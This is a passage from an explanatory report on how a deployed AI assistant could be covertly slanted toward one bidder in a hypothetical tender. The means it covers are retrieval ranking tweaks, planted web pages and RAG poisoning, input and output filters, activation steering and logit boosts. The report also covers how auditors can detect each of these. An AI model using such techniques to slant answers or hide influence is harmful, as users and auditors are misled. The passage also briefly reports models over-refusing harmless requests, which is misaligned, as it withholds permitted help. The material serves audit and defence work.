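| Audit office: Alder finished four of its last ten contracts late | Birch | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Newspaper: Birch finished the harbour road two months early | Birch | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Trade magazine: Alder won a national award for its bridges | Alder | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Council minutes: a street that Birch resurfaced needed repairs within a year | Alder | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
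| Alder's press page: Alder completed the ring road on budget | Alder | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

With $w$ at 0.1, the model receives the audit report, the magazine and the newspaper, and answers that Birch is more reliable. If someone raises $w$ to 0.3, the top three become the magazine, the council minutes and Alder's press page, and the answer changes to Alder. Putting the audit office's site on a block list while $w$ is 0.1 can also change the answer, because the council minutes move into third place and two of the three passages then favour Alder.

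An official who clicked every link would find each cited sentence accurate in all three versions. Checking an answer against its citations therefore cannot reveal this kind of slant, because the answer omits the evidence that would have changed it.

Either change could also have an innocent explanation, since old documents do mislead models. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without help, but outdated documents overrode its correct answer in 74 of 83 medical cases. This happened much less often in law (12 of 46), code (2 of 18) and policy (2 of 15), although those samples are small. A contractor who raised the recency weight could cite results like these to justify it. To show that the purpose was to help Alder, an auditor would need other evidence, such as a record of the contractor trying several weights and keeping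 the one that put Alder first.

### Who controls what the model reads

The ministry's files, the ranking and the public web are in different hands, and tampering with each leaves a different record.

| Kind of control | Who holds it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the corpus, the collection of documents being searched | The ministry's records staff, and any contractor who can add or delete files | Upload and deletion logs, old versions and backups, if someone keeps them |
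| Setting the ranking and the lists of allowed or blocked sites | The search company, the AI company, or the contractor who configures the search | Settings and their change history, normally private |
| Publishing pages for other people's search tools to find | Anyone | The pages themselves, domain registrations and archived copies, which may not show who paid |

Publishing is open to the most people but gives them the least control, since they have to guess what will rank highly. Someone who sets the ranking can test a change on the question they want to influence and see the result at once. The ranking is probably the most attractive of the three for someone who wants a lasting and well-hidden preference, because only the people who put the preference there have a direct record of it.

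### How far a few planted texts can sway an answer

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), which drew attention to this problem, reported that an attacker who added five texts for each target question to a database of millions of texts could make the model give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The size of the database offers little protection, because only the few passages closest to the question reach the model.

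The number of good passages on the same subject matters much more. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on standard sets of questions, then tested them again with extra texts containing the correct answers added to the databases. On one set, the success rate of the simpler form of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11%. A newer attack's success rate fell from 88% to 50%. Defences for detecting planted texts made little difference to most attacks.

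In these experiments, the attacker could write directly into the database. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead tested what an ordinary person could do by posting on public websites. They first collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek. The products cited certain sites heavily, and in the product with the most concentrated citations, 20 domains received 70.8% of them. Of 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited domains, 15 let a newcomer open an account and post fairly easily.

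The researchers then published articles about a concept they had made up, and eight of the ten products cited them within seven days. Where the articles appeared mattered more than how many there were. In matched tests on other little-covered topics, one article on a platform that a product already cited often had more effect than over 20 posts on a platform it seldom cited, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

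Companies already sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of making a client more visible in AI answers. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one AI product cited the vendor's material within an hour.

These results cover the easiest case, because an invented concept has no competing coverage. Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can reliably change an arbitrary answer. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain, interviewed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, fooled ChatGPT by posting one article on a personal website about which technology journalists excel at eating hot dogs. Presumably nobody else had written about that subject either. A search for "best road builder in the province" might also turn up little competing coverage.

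### The Pravda dispute

The best-known large-scale attempt to do this is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone seems to read them, and one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

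In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that Pravda was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. Many people called this "LLM grooming", a term that also covers planting text for future models to train on.

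Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used the Pravda link to support the claim. Many of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports".

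The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Almost all the Pravda links appeared in answers to very specific prompts that matched stories found on Pravda sites and hardly anywhere else. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

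NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading and malicious prompts as a test of the conditions where the stakes are highest. It adds that later replications will get different results because fact-checks appear in the meantime, and that its audits test claims in the month they spread. The point about timing fits the Pravda audit poorly, because the network had been distributing the 15 stories over a period that began in April 2022.

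The lower figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user would have seen that spring, although 13 prompts are a small sample even when repeated. The Harvard-published study is less persuasive about what the network was trying to do. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of prompts. But a propagandist who understood search would aim for subjects that nobody else covers, and the results would look the same. Alyukov and colleagues note that people can create these data voids artificially. Neither study can establish whether a false claim came from retrieved pages or from the model's training.

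Newer results fit the explanation that gaps in coverage matter most. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse, especially Bing's. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools made more errors where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

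Blocking the Pravda network's domains would not completely keep its claims out of a chatbot's search results. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to those domains on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, so a search tool could still retrieve the same claims from a trusted site.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of how chatbots used partisan websites that resemble local news outlets. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. At least one of the sites appeared in 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was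 the only source named in the text.

The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If each chatbot received the same number of prompts, these rates represent 7 and 17 answers out of 24, so only the larger differences are informative. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. The overall figure is probably higher than what voters would see in ordinary use, since the analysts built the test around these twelve sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells source ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

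*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports a second test, which involved a network of sites with no known owner. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate for Congress. It was one of 37 sites that openly allowed AI companies' crawlers and offered them plain-text lists of articles. NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 37 questions about the races the sites covered. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini never cited it, although it declined to answer seven questions, and the sites did not appear on Google's first page of results.

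Google said it had found a policy violation and acted on it, though at least one of the sites had ranked on the first page of its results earlier that month. After OpenAI replied to NPR's questions, NPR repeated one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. The same pages were available to both companies, so the contrast suggests that ranking and block lists strongly affect whether planted pages work.

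The case also shows how little may be on record about a publisher. All but one of the 37 domains had been registered within eight minutes, strong evidence of a single operator, but NPR could not find out who it was. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

Someone deliberately and secretly set up the sites to serve particular candidates, but apparently no one at OpenAI intended ChatGPT to pass on their message. It therefore seems fairer to say that the sites' operator exploited ChatGPT than that ChatGPT had a covert loyalty. That judgement becomes harder to defend the longer a company knows about such sites and leaves them in its results.

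### Licences, preferred sources and lists

Every search tool has to prefer some sources to others, and companies make different choices. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted 396,188 citations in answers about commercial brands. ChatGPT gave 64% of its citations to the brands' own websites, while Gemini gave them 17% and relied mostly on third parties such as Reddit. If the ministry's assistant behaved like ChatGPT, the firm with the better website would have an advantage even though nobody had given the assistant a loyalty to that firm.

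Licensing deals can also affect which articles a chatbot retrieves. AI companies pay some publishers for the right to use their articles, and other publishers' articles may then be harder to find or missing altogether. Poynter (2024) reported that these deals had largely left out local newsrooms. When its writer asked ChatGPT's new search whom to vote for, the results featured recommendations on Florida ballot measures from Reason, a libertarian magazine. Poynter gave no evidence that a deal caused this, and a partisan source may have been the best match because there was little local coverage to draw on.

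Users can choose to favor a source. The web page of Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), for example, invites readers to make Axios a "preferred source" on Google. A reader who accepts knows about the preference, but if an administrator at the ministry made a similar choice for the whole office, the officials might not know about it.

None of these choices is a covert loyalty merely because it helps someone. If the contractor limits the assistant's searches to "recognised trade publications" and tells the ministry, that is an editorial rule, even if Alder happens to get better coverage in the trade press. Suppose instead that Alder's parent company owns one of the magazines, and that the contractor knows this and chose the rule to exclude the audit office from the searches. The list of sites could be identical in both cases, but the second is a covert loyalty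 because the rule has a hidden purpose of serving Alder.

Since purpose is hard to prove, an auditor can start with the rule. A rule with a real editorial reason should apply to every source it describes. If the contractor excludes the audit office as "not a trade publication" but admits Alder's press page, the stated reason does not explain the list. The auditor can also ask whether the contractor would agree to print the rule beneath each answer. OpenAI's or Google's licences could easily pass that test, provided the company disclosed who was paying whom and whether payment affected ranking.

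### What an auditor needs to see

Citations are a poor substitute for a record of the search. Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT retrieved an average of 19 to 74 main candidate pages, depending on the version, and cited only six to eight. When they ran the same question 20 times, more than 40% of the candidate pages appeared only once. An auditor who repeats the official's question a week later may therefore see different evidence from what was behind the original answer.

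Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing part. Google Search and OpenAI's API together recovered only about a quarter of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited. Even data that looks like a retrieval log may not be one. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a plan to use a field called "search_results" to see what Perplexity retrieved before choosing its citations. The plan was abandoned because the field was identical to the citation list in every response collected.

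The auditor needs access to the index, the ranking rules and a log of what the software retrieved for each answer. They can search the index for documents that should be there, such as the audit office's report, and check backups for any that have disappeared. The ranking rules should include the weights, the lists of sites, any advantage for licensed publishers, and the dates of changes. A useful log would hold the rewritten queries, every candidate with its score, the candidates that a filter removed, and the exact text that reached the model. With this, the auditor could recalculate the five-passage example and discover that the answer depended on $w$.

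The saved passages also help the auditor tell a slanted search from a slanted model. The auditor should swap Alder's and Birch's names in both the bids and the saved passages, then run the model again without a new search. Swapping the names only in the bids would leave the retrieved documents praising the real Alder. If the recommendation moves to Birch, the model is following the evidence, and the auditor should examine the search more closely. If it stays with Alder, the search cannot fully explain the preference.

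Search companies have good reason to keep their ranking rules from the public, since the vendor who charged Liu and colleagues $14 would use them. A confidential inspection would reduce that risk, but the ministry may be unable to arrange one if its contractor buys search results from another company. The contractor's log would then begin with the list that company supplied and would not show any page excluded earlier. The auditor could still run the logged queries through other search engines and ask why the audit office's report appears in their results but not in the contractor's.

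## What can be changed before the model reads a question and after it answers?

The input filter, $F_{\text{in}}$, can block the official's question, rewrite it or add hidden text to it before the model reads it. The output filter, $F_{\text{out}}$, can delete, replace or shorten the model's answer. A log of the search records which documents reached the model, but not what either filter did.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, says that run-time controls of this kind are easier to modify than a model's training and need less computing power and expertise.

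Suppose the software logs exactly what the model receives and writes. The official's screen and that log could differ in several ways.

| What the software does | What the official sees | What the model's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the question | An error or a stock refusal | Nothing, because the model never ran |
| Rewrites the question | A normal answer | The rewritten question, as if the official had typed it |
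| Adds hidden text | A normal answer | The question and the extra text, perhaps with no sign of who added it |
| Replaces the answer | A stock refusal, sometimes after part of the answer has appeared | The full original answer |
| Deletes or cuts part of the answer | A shorter answer | The full original answer |

An auditor therefore needs to compare the question the official typed with the one the model received, and the answer the model wrote with the one the official read.

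### Rewriting the question

When OpenAI added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, ChatGPT rewrote the user's request as a more detailed prompt before sending it to the image model, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). ChatGPT also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and specified what people should look like. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI made the pictures more varied by changing how ChatGPT described people in the rewritten prompts, without retraining the image model.

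OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a request could alter its meaning and introduce biases. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene when the user had not asked for any. The Decoder describes an experiment with 1,891 participants in which automatic rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over its predecessor by nearly 58%.

Some customers can at least inspect the rewriting. According to Microsoft's documentation in mid-2026, customers using DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud service could not switch off prompt rewriting, but the API returned the revised prompt. People using an app built on the API will see the revised prompt only if the company that made the app displays it.

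Google was less specific about a similar problem. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people after some results proved historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the weights, the prompts or both, so the account does not show which part of the system was at fault.

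Rewriting the question could also defeat the name-swap test. Suppose the official asks which firm has the better safety record, and the software adds "on bridge projects", where Alder does well and Birch does not. The model gives an honest answer to the question it received. If an auditor swaps the names on the two firms' records, the recommendation moves to Birch, as it would with a fair model. The test finds nothing because the added words favour Alder's record, whatever name is on it. The auditor would find the added words by comparing the official's question with the one in the model's log.

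### Answers that appear and then vanish

The best-documented output filters are in Chinese chat services. When Fortune (2025) asked the DeepSeek app about Tiananmen Square, the app began to display information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope."

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured how often this happens and at which stage. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five services, five times each in English and in both Chinese scripts, and recorded the data each service sent to the browser. DeepSeek blocked 35% of the questions in English and 38% in each Chinese script at least once. Baidu's service blocked 74% to 83%, depending on the language, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked 4% to 8%. The researchers and three outside experts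 chose the questions to provoke censorship, so ordinary users would encounter it less often.

About 62% of DeepSeek's blocks came after the model had begun to answer. The service normally ended an answer with the code "stop", but it ended these with "content_filter", often after the browser had received almost the whole answer. Similarly, when Alibaba's Qwen service was asked who leads China, the model named Xi Jinping and the browser received the sentence, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. Baidu's service sometimes sent a complete answer but displayed only a word or two of it.

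Repeating a question gives some clue to whether a filter acts on the input or the output. Four of the services blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five attempts. Output blocks were much less consistent, and only 29 of 349 blocked questions triggered one every time. This makes sense because an input filter checks the same question each time, while an output filter checks a newly written answer.

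However, trained refusals are also irregular. Ablove and colleagues found that questions that drew a trained refusal did so in only about three of five attempts on average. In DeepSeek's app, a blocked question produced what looked like an ordinary reply, and the researchers needed the network traffic to tell the difference. Qwen's input filter was easier to identify because it returned an error code before any answer began. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same code from a later Qwen model and also attributes it to a filter in front of the model.

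### What remains when the filter is gone

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so researchers can run the model without the app's filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that its R1 model still censored political subjects when run privately. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored, after discarding any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. R1 gave 97.3% of them a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government and refused the other 2.7%, in both cases skipping the reasoning it usually writes first. Because the set contains only questions that R1 censored, these percentages don't measure how common the censorship is.

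The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V3.1 weights in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points appeared in 5% of the model's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

The rate can be far higher on the most sensitive subjects. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' answers to 32 questions on such subjects in Chinese and found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss almost all of this framing.

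Training can also make a model leave things out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 topics that Chinese censors often target. On nearly all of them, more of the question's keywords appeared in the reasoning than in the answer. Some of that gap is probably harmless, since models tend to restate a question while they reason.

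The app's filter mainly withdraws answers the model has already written, while training changes what the model writes. Running the weights privately therefore removes only some of the censorship, and may expose more of the kind that comes from training. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of evasive, partial or misleading answers ("soft moderation") was 15.2% higher, in relative terms, from a local copy of DeepSeek than through its API. If the API's rate were 20%, for example, the local copy's would be about 23%.

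These studies used different versions of DeepSeek and different questions, so subtracting one rate from another would not show how much the filter contributes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot make the comparison for models whose weights are private.

### Is the web version more restricted than the API?

Outsiders can still compare the answers a closed model gives when reached in two different ways. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. They wrote 100 questions and statements about religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects, and submitted each one once through the API and once through the web page. Judges decided which answer was more restricted, if either was.

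| Judge | Gemini: API more restricted | Gemini: web more restricted | ChatGPT: API more restricted | ChatGPT: web more restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

The researchers conclude that the web versions are consistently more restricted. Every judge in the table found a gap in that direction, but its size depends almost entirely on the judge. The human splits could easily be due to chance, and chance alone would match or exceed even GPT-4o's 18 to 9 split for Gemini about one time in eight. Claude found a large gap for ChatGPT, but agreed with the humans on only 14% of those pairs. A separate classifier, rating each answer on its own, found ChatGPT far more restricted on the web (86% of answers against 26%) and Gemini slightly less restricted there (78% against 89%).

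The design also leaves other explanations open. The API runs put a short instruction in the system prompt, while the web runs put it in the user's message, and Neumann and colleagues have shown that this placement can affect a model's responses. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's were shorter on the web, so the products probably differed in more than their filters. Lipphardt and colleagues say that they cannot determine the cause and that neither company discloses different policies for the API and the web. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found gaps in both directions in later tests of a different kind.

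An auditor could improve on this by asking each question several times on each route, to see how much the answers vary within a route, and by including harmless questions as a control. The auditor also needs to choose the AI judges carefully. The researchers had wanted to use Gemini as a third judge, but its API blocked every attempt on safety grounds.

### Why filters suit omission

A simple filter makes a yes-or-no decision about a piece of text, so it can remove a paragraph about Alder's missed deadlines but can't write a convincing case for Alder that fits the official's question and the rest of the answer. To do that, the filter would itself have to be a capable language model with its own instructions or training. Stock replacement text is much cruder and, as DeepSeek's users discovered, easy to notice.

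Omission can still persuade, because readers draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out. Suppose the official initially thinks Alder is as likely to be reliable as not. The assistant normally mentions missed deadlines for 80% of unreliable firms and 20% of reliable ones. If it mentions none for Alder, the official can reasonably conclude that

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{no mention})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

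If a filter deletes every mention of Alder's missed deadlines, finding none is not evidence either way, so the probability should stay at 50%. An official who does not know about the filter will still raise the probability to 80%. An error message would have given the official a reason to look elsewhere.

Refusals can also favour a principal if they protect one side and not the other. An assistant might decline to discuss "ongoing legal matters" when someone asks about Alder, yet summarise the lawsuits against Birch. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of asymmetry in ten models. They set the same political request in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, a difference that general caution doesn't obviously explain.

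The same models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express opinions, even when the event was peaceful and supported the government. An auditor who looks only for missing criticism could therefore overlook a rule that serves the principal by discouraging any gathering the state has not arranged.

Refusal counts need checking by hand. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, had very high refusal rates when asked about political figures in Russian. But it notes that its method sometimes counted a response as a refusal when the model had only reported that it did not recognise the person.

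### Moderation or favouritism?

Lawful moderation uses the same tools. A filter that deletes bomb-making instructions can delete complaints about Alder if someone changes its rules. Human rights law offers one standard for judging such rules. ECNL (2025), a European civil-society group, explains that restrictions on speech must meet tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, and that authorities should never use them to silence criticism of the government or the political opposition.

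The questions that help with a search rule, whether the operator has disclosed it and whether it treats comparable actors alike, are easier for the ministry's auditor to answer. Suppose the contractor says its output filter removes unproven allegations against companies. The auditor can write 50 allegations in two versions, one about Alder and one about Birch, and send them all through the filter without running the model. If the filter deletes 40 of the Alder versions and 5 of the Birch versions, the contractor is not applying the rule it described. There could be a lawful reason, such as a court order that bars discussion of a case against Alder, but the contractor should be able to produce the order.

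A developer can also disclose a rule without disclosing the list it relies on. OpenAI stated that DALL·E 3 had a blocklist of specific public figures. An auditor has to read the names to know whether such a list protects everyone of similar prominence or just a few favoured people. Many filters are also trained models that need their own audits. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services removed too much speech about some groups while missing implicit hate.

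China's public regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but users often cannot tell when a filter has acted on this rule. Results from Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the restrictions treat comparable governments differently. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model's weights may also pass its trained restrictions on to customers who have never heard of the Chinese rules.

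## Can behaviour be altered at run time while the weight files stay the same?

Between the two filters, the serving software runs the model and can change the values the model computes along the way. In the formula for the assistant's answer, such a change alters $f$, the computation, or $G$, the step that picks each token. The weights $\theta_k$ stay the same, so a hash of the weight file still matches the public release.

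### Adding a direction to the model's internal values

A language model processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and at each one it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations. Activation steering moves the activations along one of these directions, which makes the concept more prominent in what the model writes.

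An early paper on the method, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), finds a direction from two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. It records the activations for each prompt at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. Later methods often average the difference over many pairs, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. If $h$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer and $v$ is the direction, the software computes

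$$h' = h + a\,v$$

and the remaining layers carry on from $h'$ as if the model had produced it.

The strength $a$ sets how far the activations move. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, varied it in two open models. At low strengths, the log-odds that the model would favour the target concept rose roughly in proportion to $a$, and at higher strengths they levelled off. The model's text was most coherent and relevant near $a=0$ and became less so as the steering grew stronger. They suggest that the later layers have only learned to handle activations within a certain region, and that strong steering moves the activations outside it. They illustrate the damage with a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##".

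### From the Golden Gate Bridge to persona vectors

In the best-known public demonstration, Anthropic let people talk to an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours in 2024. Anthropic had found a pattern of activity in the model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and turned it up without adding a system prompt or doing any fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

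This demonstration was not covert, since users clicked a bridge logo to start it and the model's obsession was obvious. A subtler version would need a carefully chosen steering strength. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an open imitation of the demonstration, found that the best strength was about half the usual size of a layer's activations, and that the usable range was so narrow that one value seldom suited every prompt.

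In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to character traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers questions under both. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the remaining answers in each group. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated only 100 answers per trait.

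Researchers extracted vectors at many points during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these still steered the finished assistant. A vector may therefore keep working after further training, so an auditor should not assume that a weight update has disabled it.

Persona vectors work better for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two open models. It counted a trait as steerable if the vector raised its score by at least 10 points out of 100 from a low or middling start. By that fairly modest standard, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others were traits the models already showed strongly, such as empathy.

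### Steering politics and choices

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A classifier trained on the activations at layer 18 found a direction that, given a tweet from each party, ranked the pair correctly 94.5% of the time. Subtracting one party's average activations from the other's gave a direction that was correct only 71.5% of the time.

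Tam then pushed the activations along the stronger direction by 15% to 30% of their usual size while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable and effective. When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the quotation to a real Republican congressman. Tam could not trace it. The model invented quotations like this in both directions. In a tender, they would be a serious giveaway because an official could check them.

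The steering also failed in one example, where the model was steered right on the repeal of Obamacare but still opposed it, only citing medical charities instead of a Democratic senator. Tam gives examples rather than a success rate, so it is hard to know how typical either result is. The steering also changed answers to some questions with no political content. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Answers about which car to buy or how to power a home did not change, so whether an auditor noticed the steering could depend on which questions they asked.

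An experiment in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a choice between bids, because the model chose between two tasks. Adding a "preference vector" to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other controlled which task the model picked. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the result depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations. However, the model was choosing work for itself, not advising anyone.

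The main weakness of steering vectors is that they are unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains that a vector can work on average but in some cases do nothing, or the opposite of what its designer wanted. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 vectors for writing style on two small models. Formal tone worked well in both, but rhyme did not. Many vectors also had a weaker effect on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to build them. A vector built from chat about road builders might likewise do little in a forty-page tender evaluation. None of these experiments tested steering a model to favour one named bidder, so how well that would work is unknown.

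### Raising the score of a word

The software can also wait until the model has finished its computation and then change the logits, the scores from which it picks the next token. Suppose the assistant is about to name a road builder, and the model gives Alder a probability $p$. If the software adds $\delta$ to Alder's logit, the new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}}$$

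With $p=0.30$ and $\delta=1$, this is $0.815/(0.70+0.815)$, or about 0.54. The share of answers that name Alder rises from 30% to about 54%.

A much smaller change, such as $\delta=0.2$, is harder to notice. It raises Alder's probability from 30% to about 34.4%. A fair assistant is then almost as likely to name Alder as a biased one, so a single answer is almost no evidence of bias. If officials ask 200 such questions in a year, they will see Alder about 69 times instead of 60, which could easily be chance. Over 10,000 answers, the expected gap is about 436, more than nine standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 1,800 answers from the assistant and as many from a fair copy.

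A fixed addition is also a clumsy way to favour someone, because it makes Alder's name more likely in every sentence, including "the firm with more missed deadlines is". An auditor can check for this by asking which bid is weaker as well as which is stronger. If Alder's name comes up too often in both answers, something is probably boosting the word itself rather than changing the model's assessment of the firm.

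Advertising researchers have published more sophisticated designs. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the logits of sponsors' names in Qwen3-8B without changing its weights. A small trained module uses the model's activations to control how large the increase is and when it stops. In one example, a sponsored website appears in a list of further reading alongside Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution.

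Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers on a scale up to 90. On shopping-style searches, one version of AdSteer scored 83.5 for trust, a measure that includes freedom from bias, while a model with the advertisements in its system prompt scored 36.3. The judge was a language model, so human readers might react differently. The result is still uncomfortable because both sets of answers contained advertising, and the set that blended it in better looked less biased.

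*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as future work, that companies could pay to strengthen a model's internal features that represent them. This is an open proposal for an advertising business, and an operator could disclose such payments. But labelling the result would be difficult because, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out, when the influence lies in the framing of an answer, no single passage can be marked as sponsored.

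### Watermarks and other ordinary uses

Changing logits has ordinary uses too. Some model APIs have let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a banned word out of a children's product. If the ministry's contractor uses such a setting, an auditor can read it in the requests the contractor's software sends.

Text watermarking makes many small changes of the same kind. At each step, a secret rule marks some of the possible next tokens as preferred, and the software slightly favours them. Suppose half of all tokens would be preferred by chance, and the watermark raises the share to 60%. A single token is too little to reveal the watermark, but a 400-token answer would contain about 240 preferred tokens instead of 200, which is four standard deviations above chance. Anyone who has the rule can count the preferred tokens and conclude that the text probably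 came from the model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) cites SynthID-Text, a watermark designed for large-scale use, as proof that a serving system can continually shift token probabilities without spoiling the text.

### Has anyone used this covertly?

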